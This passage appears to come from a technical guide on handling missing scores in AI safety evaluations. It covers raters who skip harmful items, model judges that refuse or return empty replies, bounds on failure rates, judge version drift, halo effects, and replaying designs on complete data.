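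With escalation, a missing answer to one question can also leave the next one unanswered. *Skip Sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008) studies surveys that ask a follow-up question only after a positive answer to an opening one. For example, interviewers in a 1990 survey asked older men whether they needed help with daily activities, and skipped questions about six particular activities if the answer was no or missing.

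Suppose reviewers leave the screening question blank on 5 percent of items and escalate 20 percent, and experts fail to score a tenth of the escalated ones. The expert's verdict is then unknown for 5 + 2 = 7 percent of all items. This count assumes that every item the reviewers cleared is safe. If a reviewer wrongly clears an item, the expert never sees it, and the error does not appear in the data as a missing score.

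### What skipping does to a failure rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are unsafe. Evaluators skip 30 percent of the unsafe items and 5 percent of the safe ones, which leaves 70 unsafe and 855 safe items with scores. The observed failure rate is

70 / (70 + 855) = 7.6 percent

instead of 10 percent. The usual 95 percent interval runs from 5.9 to 9.3 percent and misses the true rate. With 10,000 items and the same skipping, it would run from 7.0 to 8.1 percent, so a larger study would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

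Manski and Molinari show what the data can establish with no assumption about the missing answers. At one extreme, all 75 skipped items are safe and the rate is 70/1,000, or 7.0 percent. At the other, all 75 are unsafe and the rate is 145/1,000, or 14.5 percent. The distance between these bounds always equals the missing share, here 7.5 percentage points. (With unequal assignment probabilities, the analyst weights the items before calculating the share.)

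Between the extremes, the overall rate depends on *q*, the share of skipped items that are unsafe:

overall rate = 7.0 + 7.5 × *q* percent

Ignoring the skipped items amounts to assuming that *q* is 7.6 percent, the same as among the scored items. In the example, *q* is 40 percent. If a team assumes that skipped items are at least as likely to be unsafe as scored ones, it can raise the lower bound from 7.0 to 7.6 percent.

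The bounds on the difference between two systems are wider than the bounds on either system alone, because the two widths add. This is true even when the same person scores both systems, which cancels that person's harshness. If each system is missing 7.5 percent of its scores, the bounds on the difference are 15 points apart.

### When a judge's score repairs the bias

If a model judge has scored every item, the analyst can use its scores to adjust for the skipping. Suppose the judge flags 80 percent of the unsafe items and 5 percent of the safe ones, for a total of 125 flagged items. Using the items that people scored, the analyst calculates one unsafe rate for flagged items and another for unflagged items, then averages the two rates with weights of 125 and 875.

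Whether this works depends on why people skipped. Both rows below have the same judge, the same skipping rates for safe and unsafe items, and the same raw estimate of 7.6 percent.

| What the skipping depends on | Flagged items skipped | Unflagged items skipped | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the judge flagged the item | 36.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Only whether the item is unsafe | 21.0% | 5.6% | 8.6% |

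The first row might describe people who skip items with graphic language, if that language also triggers the judge's flag. Within the flagged group, the skipped items are then no more likely to be unsafe than the scored ones, so the adjustment removes all of the bias. In the second row, people also skip unsafe items that the judge missed, and the adjustment removes only about two fifths of the bias. With a better judge that flagged 95 percent of unsafe items and 1 percent of safe ones, the second row's estimate would improve to 9.6 percent.

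The repair can make the estimate worse if the judge fails on the same items as the people. Suppose a judge is always right when it gives a score, and it scores the 45 safe items that people skipped but refuses to score the 30 unsafe ones. Adding those 45 scores lowers the estimate to 70/970, or 7.2 percent, which is further from the truth than before. The bounds still narrow, to 7.0 and 10.0 percent, because only 30 items remain unknown.

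If the judge refuses all 75 skipped items and no others, its scores can't improve either the estimate or the bounds. Often, though, it will also refuse some items that people did score, and those human scores give some idea of how people would score the other refused items. An analyst should therefore treat "refused" as a third category, alongside "safe" and "unsafe".

### Judges that refuse or return nothing

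In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used a Claude model to judge systems that answer in Brazilian Portuguese. Their benchmark had six safety prompts, and the judge refused to score any response to two of them. The software averaged the scores for the other four without warning that the sample had shrunk. The researchers then found the same gap in all eight earlier sets of results from this benchmark. An error log wouldn't have shown the gap, because the provider returns a refusal as a successful reply.

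Refusals also depend on the judge. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked judges which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 about 5 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them.

For Sonnet, 1,000 requests produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the software couldn't read. Counting the refusals as formatting errors would give an error rate of 42 percent, but the rate among requests that Sonnet attempted was 22 percent. Companies also label refusals differently, so a program that recognizes only one company's label will report zero refusals for the others.

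Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a judge gives the same verdict when a request is reworded. Refusals left 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs of requests without a usable comparison, so the researchers reported bounds of 0.486 and 0.746 on the agreement rate. They also compared the three Claude judges on only the items that all three had answered, and the results barely changed. This restriction makes the comparison between judges fairer, but it does not show how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused.

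A small share of missing scores can affect many items. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges on an AI dental hygiene coach, with seven questions about each of 1,200 responses. One judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, failed to give 1.6 percent of its scores, spread over 10.4 percent of the responses. An analysis restricted to fully scored responses would drop all of these, whereas maximum likelihood can use their remaining scores. The gaps were concentrated in two questions (correctness and completeness) and in longer prompts. Rerunning the requests for the missing scores under the same settings reproduced the same gaps.

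Failures can be far rarer on harmless material. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) describe, in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, an earlier study in which ChatGPT filled in a ten-question personality test 20,000 times and only 19 replies were unusable. For their own study they chose a 44-question form, partly because they expected a longer one to produce many more missing answers. If they are right, asking a judge only a few questions per request, as a split design does, could reduce failures as well as cost.

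Whole files of scores can also go missing. The audit in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found 109 to 112 refusal-score files missing for each of three harmfulness benchmarks. If a result depends on those scores, the paper shows it only where the scores are available.

Anand found two failures that had gone unnoticed at first. Each judge was supposed to score every response three times, to measure how much its scores varied between runs. But the service that passed requests to the models had saved the first replies and returned identical copies for 99.8 percent of the repeats. The judges therefore seemed perfectly consistent. A copied reply is a missing score that looks like a real one in the data. Anand detected the copies only because the log included an identifier for each reply.

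The other failure was that reasoning models returned empty text, because the limit on reply length left room only for a score. In one test a judge returned so many empty replies that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 items. Anand also excluded Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, because 13 percent of its replies were empty. Excluding a judge keeps the table complete, but it changes the panel, and the items dropped with the judge may not be typical.

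### How often people skip harmful items

Many studies let people skip harmful material, but published skip rates seem to be rare. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) come closest to providing one in *Whose View of Safety?*. They asked people how harmful they found AI-generated images, chosen partly because earlier raters had disagreed about them. The main results contain 31,980 responses from 637 people, or about 50 each. Each person was also assigned 50 images, so either people skipped very little or the total includes skips.

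Even if skipping was rare in that study, it may be more common elsewhere. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to see harmful content, showed them examples beforehand and let them leave at any time. They also marked people with fewer than 45 annotations as low quality and excluded them from the main results. A rule like this can remove the people who skip most, so a safety team should count each person's skips before applying it.

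Their interface showed the prompt first and hid the image until the rater chose to see it. A rater who skipped before opening the image had seen only the prompt, which is on record, so the analyst can treat the missing score as missing at random given the prompt and the rater. A skip after opening the image could depend on the image itself.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters had to read a conversation before deciding whether to rate it. Two mentioned skipping a dialogue about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Such skips may well depend on how bad the response was. They also protect raters less than skipping before reading would.

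The instructions in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) allowed annotators to skip any row by leaving it blank and telling the researchers. Annotators were also supposed to leave unreadable rows blank and note the row numbers separately. A blank cell alone doesn't show whether an item was distressing or unreadable, so a "skipped because" menu in the same row would be safer than separate messages.

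### Zero probabilities and pairs never scored together

Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being scored, because they have no scores to weight. Suppose 4 percent of the items are restricted to cleared staff, and the study has no cleared staff. If 8 percent of the other items are unsafe, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.7 to 11.7 percent, no matter how many unrestricted items the team scores.

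Giving every restricted item even a small chance of being scored solves this. If 400 of 10,000 items are restricted and cleared staff score a random 2 percent of those 400, each of the eight scored items stands for 50. The estimate is imprecise but unbiased.

The doubly robust estimator doesn't avoid this problem. It can predict the restricted scores from a model judge's scores, but the prediction formula is fitted only to unrestricted items, and there are no restricted scores to correct it with.

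Researchers sometimes deliberately give some items no chance of being scored. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) limited how toxic the text could be, to protect raters from abuse aimed at their own identities. This was a reasonable choice, but the ratings can't show how people would judge text above the limit. The two prompts that Menezes and colleagues' judge refused to score have the same problem. Whether a score is missing depends only on the prompt, so the scores are technically missing at random, but the judge scored neither prompt for any system.

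Unplanned gaps can also make a correlation impossible to estimate by removing every row that has scores for both columns. For example, if only chemists judge whether instructions would work, only cleared staff judge whether the information is secret, and the two groups never see the same item, nobody can estimate how often both answers are yes. The EM algorithm may still return a correlation, but its value will depend on the algorithm's starting point.

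A third column can narrow the possibilities. If columns 1 and 2 have correlations *ρ*₁₃ and *ρ*₂₃ with a model judge's scores, their correlation with each other must lie between

*ρ*₁₃*ρ*₂₃ − √[(1 − *ρ*₁₃²)(1 − *ρ*₂₃²)] and *ρ*₁₃*ρ*₂₃ + √[(1 − *ρ*₁₃²)(1 − *ρ*₂₃²)]

If both correlations with the judge are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1. If both are 0.5, it is −0.5 to 1, which is almost no help.

A pair can also lose only some of its joint scores and still have too few left. The optimal eight-column design gave each cross-topic pair about 78 rows. If 10 percent of items are unsafe, about eight of those rows are unsafe. If a different evaluator answers each question, and each independently skips 30 percent of unsafe items, only about four of those eight rows will have both scores.

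### Simulations with incomplete tables

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested how well statistical models perform under all three kinds of missingness. They simulated tables of 1,000 AI systems (rows) by 1,000 benchmark prompts (columns), with each cell recording whether the system answered correctly. Their model gives each system an ability, and each prompt an easiness and a measure of how sharply it separates strong from weak systems. They removed some cells and tried to recover these parameters, repeating each test 50 times.

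When up to 80 percent of cells were missing completely at random, most methods were about equally accurate, and accuracy fell as more cells were missing. The results were similar in the missing-at-random test, where cells further down and to the right were more likely to be missing. That test was easy because the simulation had assigned abilities and prompt difficulties at random, so a cell's position was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

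Qu and colleagues made scores missing not at random by deleting every wrong answer to some of the prompts. Their method still ranked the systems well and recovered the underlying scores accurately. The standard R package mirt failed to produce any estimates, even when few prompts were affected, so the user would at least know that something was wrong.

A method can rank systems well and still estimate their failure rates badly. In these simulations, systems answer about half the prompts correctly on average. If 30 percent of the prompts lost all their wrong answers, the plain average of the remaining cells would be 0.50/0.85, or 59 percent correct. The ranking could still be right because every system loses its wrong answers on the same prompts. The simulated data also fit the assumed model perfectly, which real safety scores won't do.

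Qu and colleagues list safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, among the causes of cells missing completely at random. This seems wrong for safety evaluations, since the refusals that Menezes and colleagues and Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded depended heavily on the prompt or the judge. Qu and colleagues also intend their not-at-random test to cover prompts that trigger a system's safety mechanisms, and assuming that refusals are not random is the more realistic starting point.

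### A procedure for unplanned gaps

1. **Save the assignment probabilities.** Before collecting scores, store the chance that each item had of going to each evaluator for each question. If a rule or a reviewer changes an assignment later, record the reason and keep the original.
2. **Log every request, including the failures.** Give each one a single outcome, such as scored, refused, unreadable, empty, timed out, skipped before opening or skipped after opening. The outcomes should add up to the number of scores the design called for. For model judges, also keep the raw reply and its identifier, and check for copies.
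3. **Look for patterns.** Compare the missing rates by harm category, evaluator, prompt length and judge's score. For each pair of columns, count the rows that still have both scores.
4. **Send a random share of the skipped items to a second evaluator.** Choose someone who has agreed to read such material, and have both evaluators score some ordinary items, so that a difference in harshness doesn't look like a difference in danger.
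5. **Report the bounds.** Publish them next to the estimate, with the number of missing scores and their causes.

In the example with 75 skipped items, suppose the second evaluator scores a random 25 and finds 10 unsafe. The estimated failure rate is

(70 + 75 × 10/25) / 1,000 = 10 percent

The estimate's standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if nobody had skipped anything. The second evaluator's 25 scores remove the bias, as long as that evaluator applies the same standard as the first.

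The second evaluator may skip items too. If 5 of the 25 remain unscored and 8 of the other 20 are unsafe, the bounds are 9.4 and 10.9 percent, still much closer together than the original 7.0 and 14.5 percent. Sampling error widens both ranges, so the team should calculate it for each bound.

For rare harms, the team should try to follow up every skipped item. If 0.1 percent of the scored items are unsafe and 1 percent of all scores are missing, the upper bound on the unsafe rate, which counts every missing score as unsafe, is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the observed rate.

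## Checking whether the pilot's correlations still hold

An A-optimal design is best only for the variances and correlations the planner put into it, which usually come from a pilot on an earlier AI system. If these have changed since, the team may waste some of the budget by buying the wrong mix of scores. It may also use an outdated rule to predict the scores it didn't buy, which can do more damage because it can bias the final estimate or make it less precise than expert scores alone.

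### The cost of a poor allocation

Suppose a team has 900 expert scores to divide between two questions, and a model judge has already scored every item. The team should divide them in proportion to the square root of each question's unpredicted variance, which is the part of the variance in expert scores that the judge's scores don't predict. This variance is the same for both questions, so each should get 450 scores. But the pilot's estimate is four times the true value for one question and correct for the other, so the team collects 600 scores for the first and 300 for the second. The sum of the variances of the two estimated means is then 12.5 percent higher than it would be with 450 scores each.

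Wrong correlations often do little harm here. If the judge's correlation with the expert is really 0.4 on both questions but the pilot estimate for one of them was 0.8, the unpredicted variance for that question is wrong by a factor of 2.3, and the loss is less than 5 percent. A twofold error in that variance would mean a loss of 3 percent, and a ninefold error a loss of 33 percent.

Zikun Ye and Hema Yoganarasimhan prove a general limit in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*. If no question's unpredicted variance is wrong by more than a factor of e^*ε*, the weighted sum of variances is at most cosh²(*ε*/2) times its minimum, or about 1 + *ε*²/4 times for small errors. Only relative errors matter, because doubling every guess leaves the division unchanged. In the example, the planner can therefore rescale the guesses so that one is twice too high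 and the other twice too low. The limit is then exactly 12.5 percent. (An error shared by all questions still makes the team misjudge how many scores it needs in total.)

Ye and Yoganarasimhan also tested allocation without any pilot on the new questions. They used past surveys to estimate, from a question's wording and answer options, how much variance in human answers the AI model would leave unpredicted. Compared with dividing human answers equally and using no AI model, their method lowered the mean squared error by 11.4 percent in a behavioural-economics survey and 10.5 percent in a political one. When they learned from one survey and applied the result to the other, which used a different AI model, the allocation still achieved 68 percent of the possible gain. Safety questions may transfer less well, but rough guesses are probably good enough for dividing a budget. Bayesian and minimax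 designs protect only against the loss from allocating on poor guesses.

### The cost of an old coefficient

When the expert scores only some of the items, the analyst uses the judge's scores to adjust the expert's mean:

estimate = expert's mean + *b* × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on the expert's items)

If both evaluators' scores have a variance of 1, the best coefficient *b* is the correlation between them. The $2,000 design planned for a correlation of 0.8 had 176 expert scores and 2,353 judge scores. The table gives the variance of its estimate if the true correlation is lower.

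| True correlation | Keeping *b* = 0.8 | Re-estimating *b* | 200 expert scores, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.6 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4 | 0.0057 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 0.0073 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 |
| 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0057 | 0.0050 |

At a true correlation of 0.4, the old coefficient makes the estimate worse than if the team had never used the judge. Re-estimating the coefficient lowers the variance from 0.0057 to 0.0048, slightly better than using experts alone. The best design for a correlation of 0.4 would have reached 0.0046. Buying the wrong mix raises the variance by about 6 percent, and keeping the old coefficient raises it by another 17 percent.

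Re-estimating the coefficient needs no extra data, because 176 items already have both expert and judge scores. Fitting a slope to that many items adds less than 1 percent to the variance. If the judge is useless, the team has lost only the money it spent on the judge, which leaves the variance 13 percent higher than with experts alone. Keeping the old coefficient would leave it 80 percent higher than with experts alone.

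With plenty of judge scores, adjusting an estimate with them makes it worse if the right coefficient is less than half the one the analyst uses. Ye and Yoganarasimhan derive this for a coefficient fixed at 1, which takes the judge's scores at face value. In their two surveys, the best coefficient was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one and 40 of 133 in the other. Their preferred method re-estimates the coefficient from the new answers and keeps it between 0 and 1. With enough answers, its confidence intervals remain valid even if the allocation was poor.

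*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives an example from a study of deforestation. When a simple linear model replaced a good prediction model, the adjusted estimate needed 40 labelled points to detect the effect, compared with 35 for an estimate that used the labels alone.

The standard error should also come from the new scores. If a team reported the planned variance of 0.0023 when the true one was 0.0057, its 95 percent intervals would contain the true mean only about 79 percent of the time.

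As long as the expert scores a random sample of the new items, an old coefficient adds variance but no bias. Bias appears when the team fills in missing expert scores with the old rule and treats them as real. In the $2,000 design, the expert doesn't see 92.5 percent of the items. If the old rule scores those items a tenth of a standard deviation too high on average, the mean will be 0.0925 standard deviations too high. That error is larger than the standard error, and buying more judge scores won't reduce it.

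### Why correlations move

A judge's correlation with the expert can fall even if the judge hasn't changed. In this invented example, the judge catches 80 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones for both systems, but the new system produces a smaller share of unsafe responses.

| | Pilot system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 2% |
| Correlation between judge and expert | 0.75 | 0.43 |
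| Best coefficient | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Variance with the best coefficient, compared with experts alone | 44% lower | 18% lower |
| Variance with the pilot's coefficient, compared with experts alone | 44% lower | 62% higher |

Most of the flags on the new system are false alarms, so each flag should count for much less. A team testing successive versions of an improving system should expect this. The last two rows assume that judge scores are plentiful.

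A new system can also fail in new ways. An older system might give dangerous instructions mainly when it also encourages the user, so the two questions correlate strongly. A newer one that refuses openly malicious requests but answers them when they are posed as chemistry exercises will give instructions without encouragement, which weakens the correlation. New attacks can have the same effect on an unchanged system. An attack that hides the request in a code or a story may also fool the judge and so lower the judge's correlation with the expert.

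### When a judge changes version

Third, the judge can change. Sunkavalli audited twelve model judges on student essays and found a 219-point range in harshness. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. The table gives the change in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and each judge's correlation with human grades.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
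|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

All five changes in harshness were larger than chance would explain, but no correlation changed by more than 0.03. A design planned with the old judge would therefore still divide the budget sensibly with the new one, but the old calibration would be badly wrong. If a team scored one group of essays with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good group with Sonnet 4.6, the second group would seem 133 points worse, or about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human grades. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed this false difference on average, with a typical remaining error of about 7 points.

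Two trained human graders of the same English essays differed by at most 1 percent of the score range on average, while the model judges spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. On two of four essay sets, the judges also compressed the scale, scoring weak essays too generously compared with strong ones. The analyst then has to correct the slope of the calibration as well as its level.

Scoring a small set of fixed items with both the old and new versions of a model can reveal a change in harshness. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays would be enough to detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while detecting the smallest would take about 100. The team should store the old version's scores because it may lose access to that version. During the study, a provider withdrew Sonnet 4 between the scoring of the Portuguese and English essays. Some model names can also switch to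 a different version without notice.

A team also needs new expert scores, because this check doesn't show whether the judge still agrees with the expert about which items are worse. If scores are roughly normal, about 20 items are enough to detect a fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 with 80 percent power, but detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 150. When only 2 percent of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 50 items contains one unsafe response on average, which gives almost no information about the correlation.

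Buying scores in batches lets the team change the design as it learns. In the $2,000 design, the first batch might be 50 expert scores and 667 judge scores. If the observed correlation is 0.4, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, which rules out the planned 0.8. The best design for 0.4 has 192 expert scores and 836 judge scores, and the team can still switch to it because it hasn't yet bought more than that of either. It couldn't switch if it had bought all 2,353 judge scores on the first day.

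### Questions that share a context

The pilot can give the wrong correlations even if nothing has changed since. Pilots usually ask every question about each item, because the planner needs all the correlations. An evaluator's overall impression of an item may then influence all their answers about it. This halo effect raises the correlations between questions. If the main study puts the questions in separate requests or gives them to different evaluators, much of that extra correlation disappears.

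For example, the pilot might find a correlation of 0.6 between danger and encouragement, of which 0.2 comes from the halo. With 2,000 danger scores and 1,000 encouragement scores, the planner expects the encouragement estimate to be as precise as one from 1,220 encouragement scores alone. Without the halo, the correlation is 0.4 and the equivalent number is only 1,090, so more than half of the expected gain is lost. If the same evaluator still answers both questions in one sitting, some of the halo remains and the loss is smaller.

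Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation remaining between a judge's five sub-scores after a statistical model removes the effects of essay quality and judge harshness. Halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper judges gave each sub-score in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The total correlation between sub-scores falls by a smaller proportion, because good essays tend to be good in several respects.

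It is unclear whether model judges have a stronger halo than people. When judges and trained graders scored the same essays, no judge had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two graders. An initial comparison had suggested that judges might have a stronger halo, but it was between different essay sets. The measure depends heavily on how the analyst fits the statistical model. The same human graders had values between 0 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another, so a planner can't simply subtract a published halo figure from a pilot's correlations.

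Long questionnaires can also weaken correlations. In Peytchev and Peytcheva's survey on diet and exercise, people who reported eating plenty of vegetables were expected to report eating fewer sweets. The correlation was −0.29 when the questions came early and −0.15 when they came late, probably because tired respondents paid less attention, though the difference is barely larger than chance would explain. The answers also explained less of the variance in body mass index when the questions came late (17 percent instead of 25 percent).

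The researchers left out the versions that listed several questions on one page, because some people gave every question the same answer, which raised the correlations. A long pilot can therefore overstate correlations because of halo effects and careless answering, or understate them because of fatigue.

In the imitated split, where a model filled in a random third of the early answers, the correlation between vegetables and sweets was −0.22, and the share of variance explained was 18 percent. Filling in answers weakened the relationships, in one case almost as much as fatigue did. A model that treated the answers as categories preserved the relationships better (−0.25 and 22 percent), but gave a much wider interval for the correlation. A team that uses one split study as the pilot for the next should therefore estimate the correlations from the observed scores by maximum likelihood, not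 from a filled-in table.

The safest pilot for a split study asks questions the same way the main study will. A planner can test for context effects by giving the full set of questions on a random half of the pilot items and only two at a time on the other half. To tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.4 with 80 percent power, the planner needs about 220 items in each half that have both scores.

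### Borrowing from earlier AI systems

Teams that test many AI systems can also predict a new system's scores from earlier systems' scores on the same prompts. These correlations can become outdated too, and researchers have tested this risk more thoroughly here than for model judges.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) describe each system by a short list of abilities and each question by the abilities it requires. Their method first assumes that a new system has the average abilities of earlier ones. It then picks one question at a time, favouring those with uncertain outcomes and those that reveal most about the system's abilities, and updates its predictions after each answer. Every question always has some chance of being picked. The final estimate corrects for the prediction errors on the selected questions, so poor predictions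 widen the confidence interval but don't cause bias.

Researchers tested the method on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half to predict the newer half. When the older models' records were complete, 1,500 questions from a 12,000-question test gave as narrow an interval with the method as 7,515 random questions did. The 95 percent intervals contained the true score close to 95 percent of the time, and this didn't get worse for later models. With only 0.1 percent of the older records, the advantage over simpler methods was small and disappeared at the largest budgets. With no history or other useful information, the method can't be expected to beat random sampling.

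In *CollabEval*, Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) fill in the whole table of scores for systems and prompts, then correct the result. To measure the errors fairly, they hide each known score of the new system while predicting it. On five benchmarks, when the new system had scores on only a small share of the prompts, their confidence intervals were on average more than 20 percent narrower than those from a plain average. The intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, as intended. Without the correction, the intervals missed the true value too often, and the errors were sometimes larger than those of the plain average.

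The choice of earlier systems affected how much the method saved but not whether its intervals were valid. A random set of earlier systems worked best, and a set of only the lowest-scoring ones worked worst. As with a judge's coefficient, Fisch and colleagues re-estimate the weight given to the predictions. In large samples, this makes the variance no higher than that of a plain average.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict a model's total score on a benchmark it hasn't been run on. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explain most of the differences between models. They then predicted scores for 27 models, using only scores from earlier releases and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

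These medians count each known score as an error of zero, so part of the improvement is automatic. If a model has 30 scores and 10 are known, the reported median is about the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. Predictions were also less accurate when the earlier models were old or none resembled the new one.

Their method is poorly suited to estimating safety failure rates. An error of five points is tolerable on a mathematics test, but it makes an estimate useless when the failure rate is 2 percent. A benchmark called "Safety" was also among the five most weakly linked to the main factor, general capability, so a team can't assume that a more capable system is correspondingly safer.

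Predictions fail most clearly for systems stronger than any in the training data. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, scoring a random sample of questions and predicting the rest by regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. For stronger models, few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. A method with a correction like the doubly robust estimator's did so consistently, but Zhang and colleagues describe its gains as generally modest.

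*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern. It trained methods on the weakest 50 or 70 percent of models, then used them to predict the scores of the strongest 30 percent from a tenth of the questions. The plain average of a random sample beat every uncorrected method, and the corrected method was not clearly better than that average.

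The fivefold saving that Wu and colleagues found doesn't contradict this. They separated the models by release date, and a later model doesn't have to be stronger or fail on different questions. Many models on Hugging Face, the site behind the leaderboard, are fine-tuned variants of the same base models. A safety team that tests weekly versions of one system can reasonably expect large savings from its earlier scores. A team that tests a new generation of systems should plan for almost no savings and keep the correction.

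### Replaying the design on complete scores

Before relying on an optimized design, a team can test it on existing data with no missing scores, such as the DICES ratings or the team's own last full study. The team hides some of the scores, estimates the means from the rest and compares these estimates with the means of the full data.

1. **Separate old from new.** Treat the earlier systems or attacks as the pilot and the later ones as the main study. A random division would test the design only on data that resemble the pilot. For a harder test, *BayesAME* (2026) predicts the ten best models, discards the next 20 percent and learns only from weaker ones. A safety team could similarly leave out a whole family of attacks.
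2. **Fix the designs.** Calculate each candidate design from the pilot rows alone, and add random splitting at the same cost.
3. **Draw and hide.** Draw rows from the main study with replacement, then hide the scores that each design wouldn't have bought. Without replacement, a design that scores a question on every row would reproduce its mean exactly and appear to have no error.
4. **Estimate.** Calculate the means and their 95 percent intervals with the method planned for the real study, including the re-estimated coefficient. Also try the pilot's coefficient, to see how much damage it would do.
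5. **Repeat and compare.** After 1,000 repetitions, compare the designs' average squared errors and the share of intervals that contain the true mean.

With 1,000 repetitions, a share between 93.6 and 96.4 percent is consistent with the intended 95 percent. If random splitting reaches this range and the optimized design doesn't, the optimized design's precision is misleading. All designs should use the same drawn rows in each repetition, so that lucky draws don't favour one of them. More repetitions reduce the noise in the simulation, but they can't make up for a small table, such as one with 300 items and six failures, which gives little information about rare harms.

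The replay should also compare the planned variance with the observed variance. If the optimized design beats random splitting but has twice the planned variance, it is still the better choice, but the budget is too small.

A replay can't detect context effects. Evaluators answered all the questions together when they created the complete table, so any halo or fatigue effects are in both the hidden and visible scores. Of these tests, only a pilot with both long and short forms can detect such effects. A replay also doesn't account for scores that evaluators would skip, unless the team hides some of those too.

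### When to split at random

Random splitting is the better choice in any of these cases:

- In the replay, the optimized design doesn't reduce the error on the later systems by more than the simulation noise.
- Its intervals contain the true mean too rarely, while those from random splitting are accurate.
- The new system is much stronger than the earlier ones, or the attacks are of a new kind, and the team has no complete scores from anything similar.
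- The pilot has only a handful of rows for many pairs of questions, or it asked them in a different context.

The loss from using random pairs instead of the optimal design is usually small, about 4 percent in the eight-column example and 14 percent with sixteen columns. Random pairs also make a better pilot for the next study. With 4,000 rows and eight questions, each pair of questions appears together on about 143 rows, compared with 78 for cross-topic pairs under the optimal design.

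A team that splits at random can still use correlated questions and judge scores in the analysis by estimating the coefficients from the new data. Plain column averages are better only when there are too few new scores to estimate those coefficients well. With 20 expert-scored items, estimating one slope adds about 6 percent to the variance. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 can remove at most 4 percent, so using its scores would increase the variance overall.
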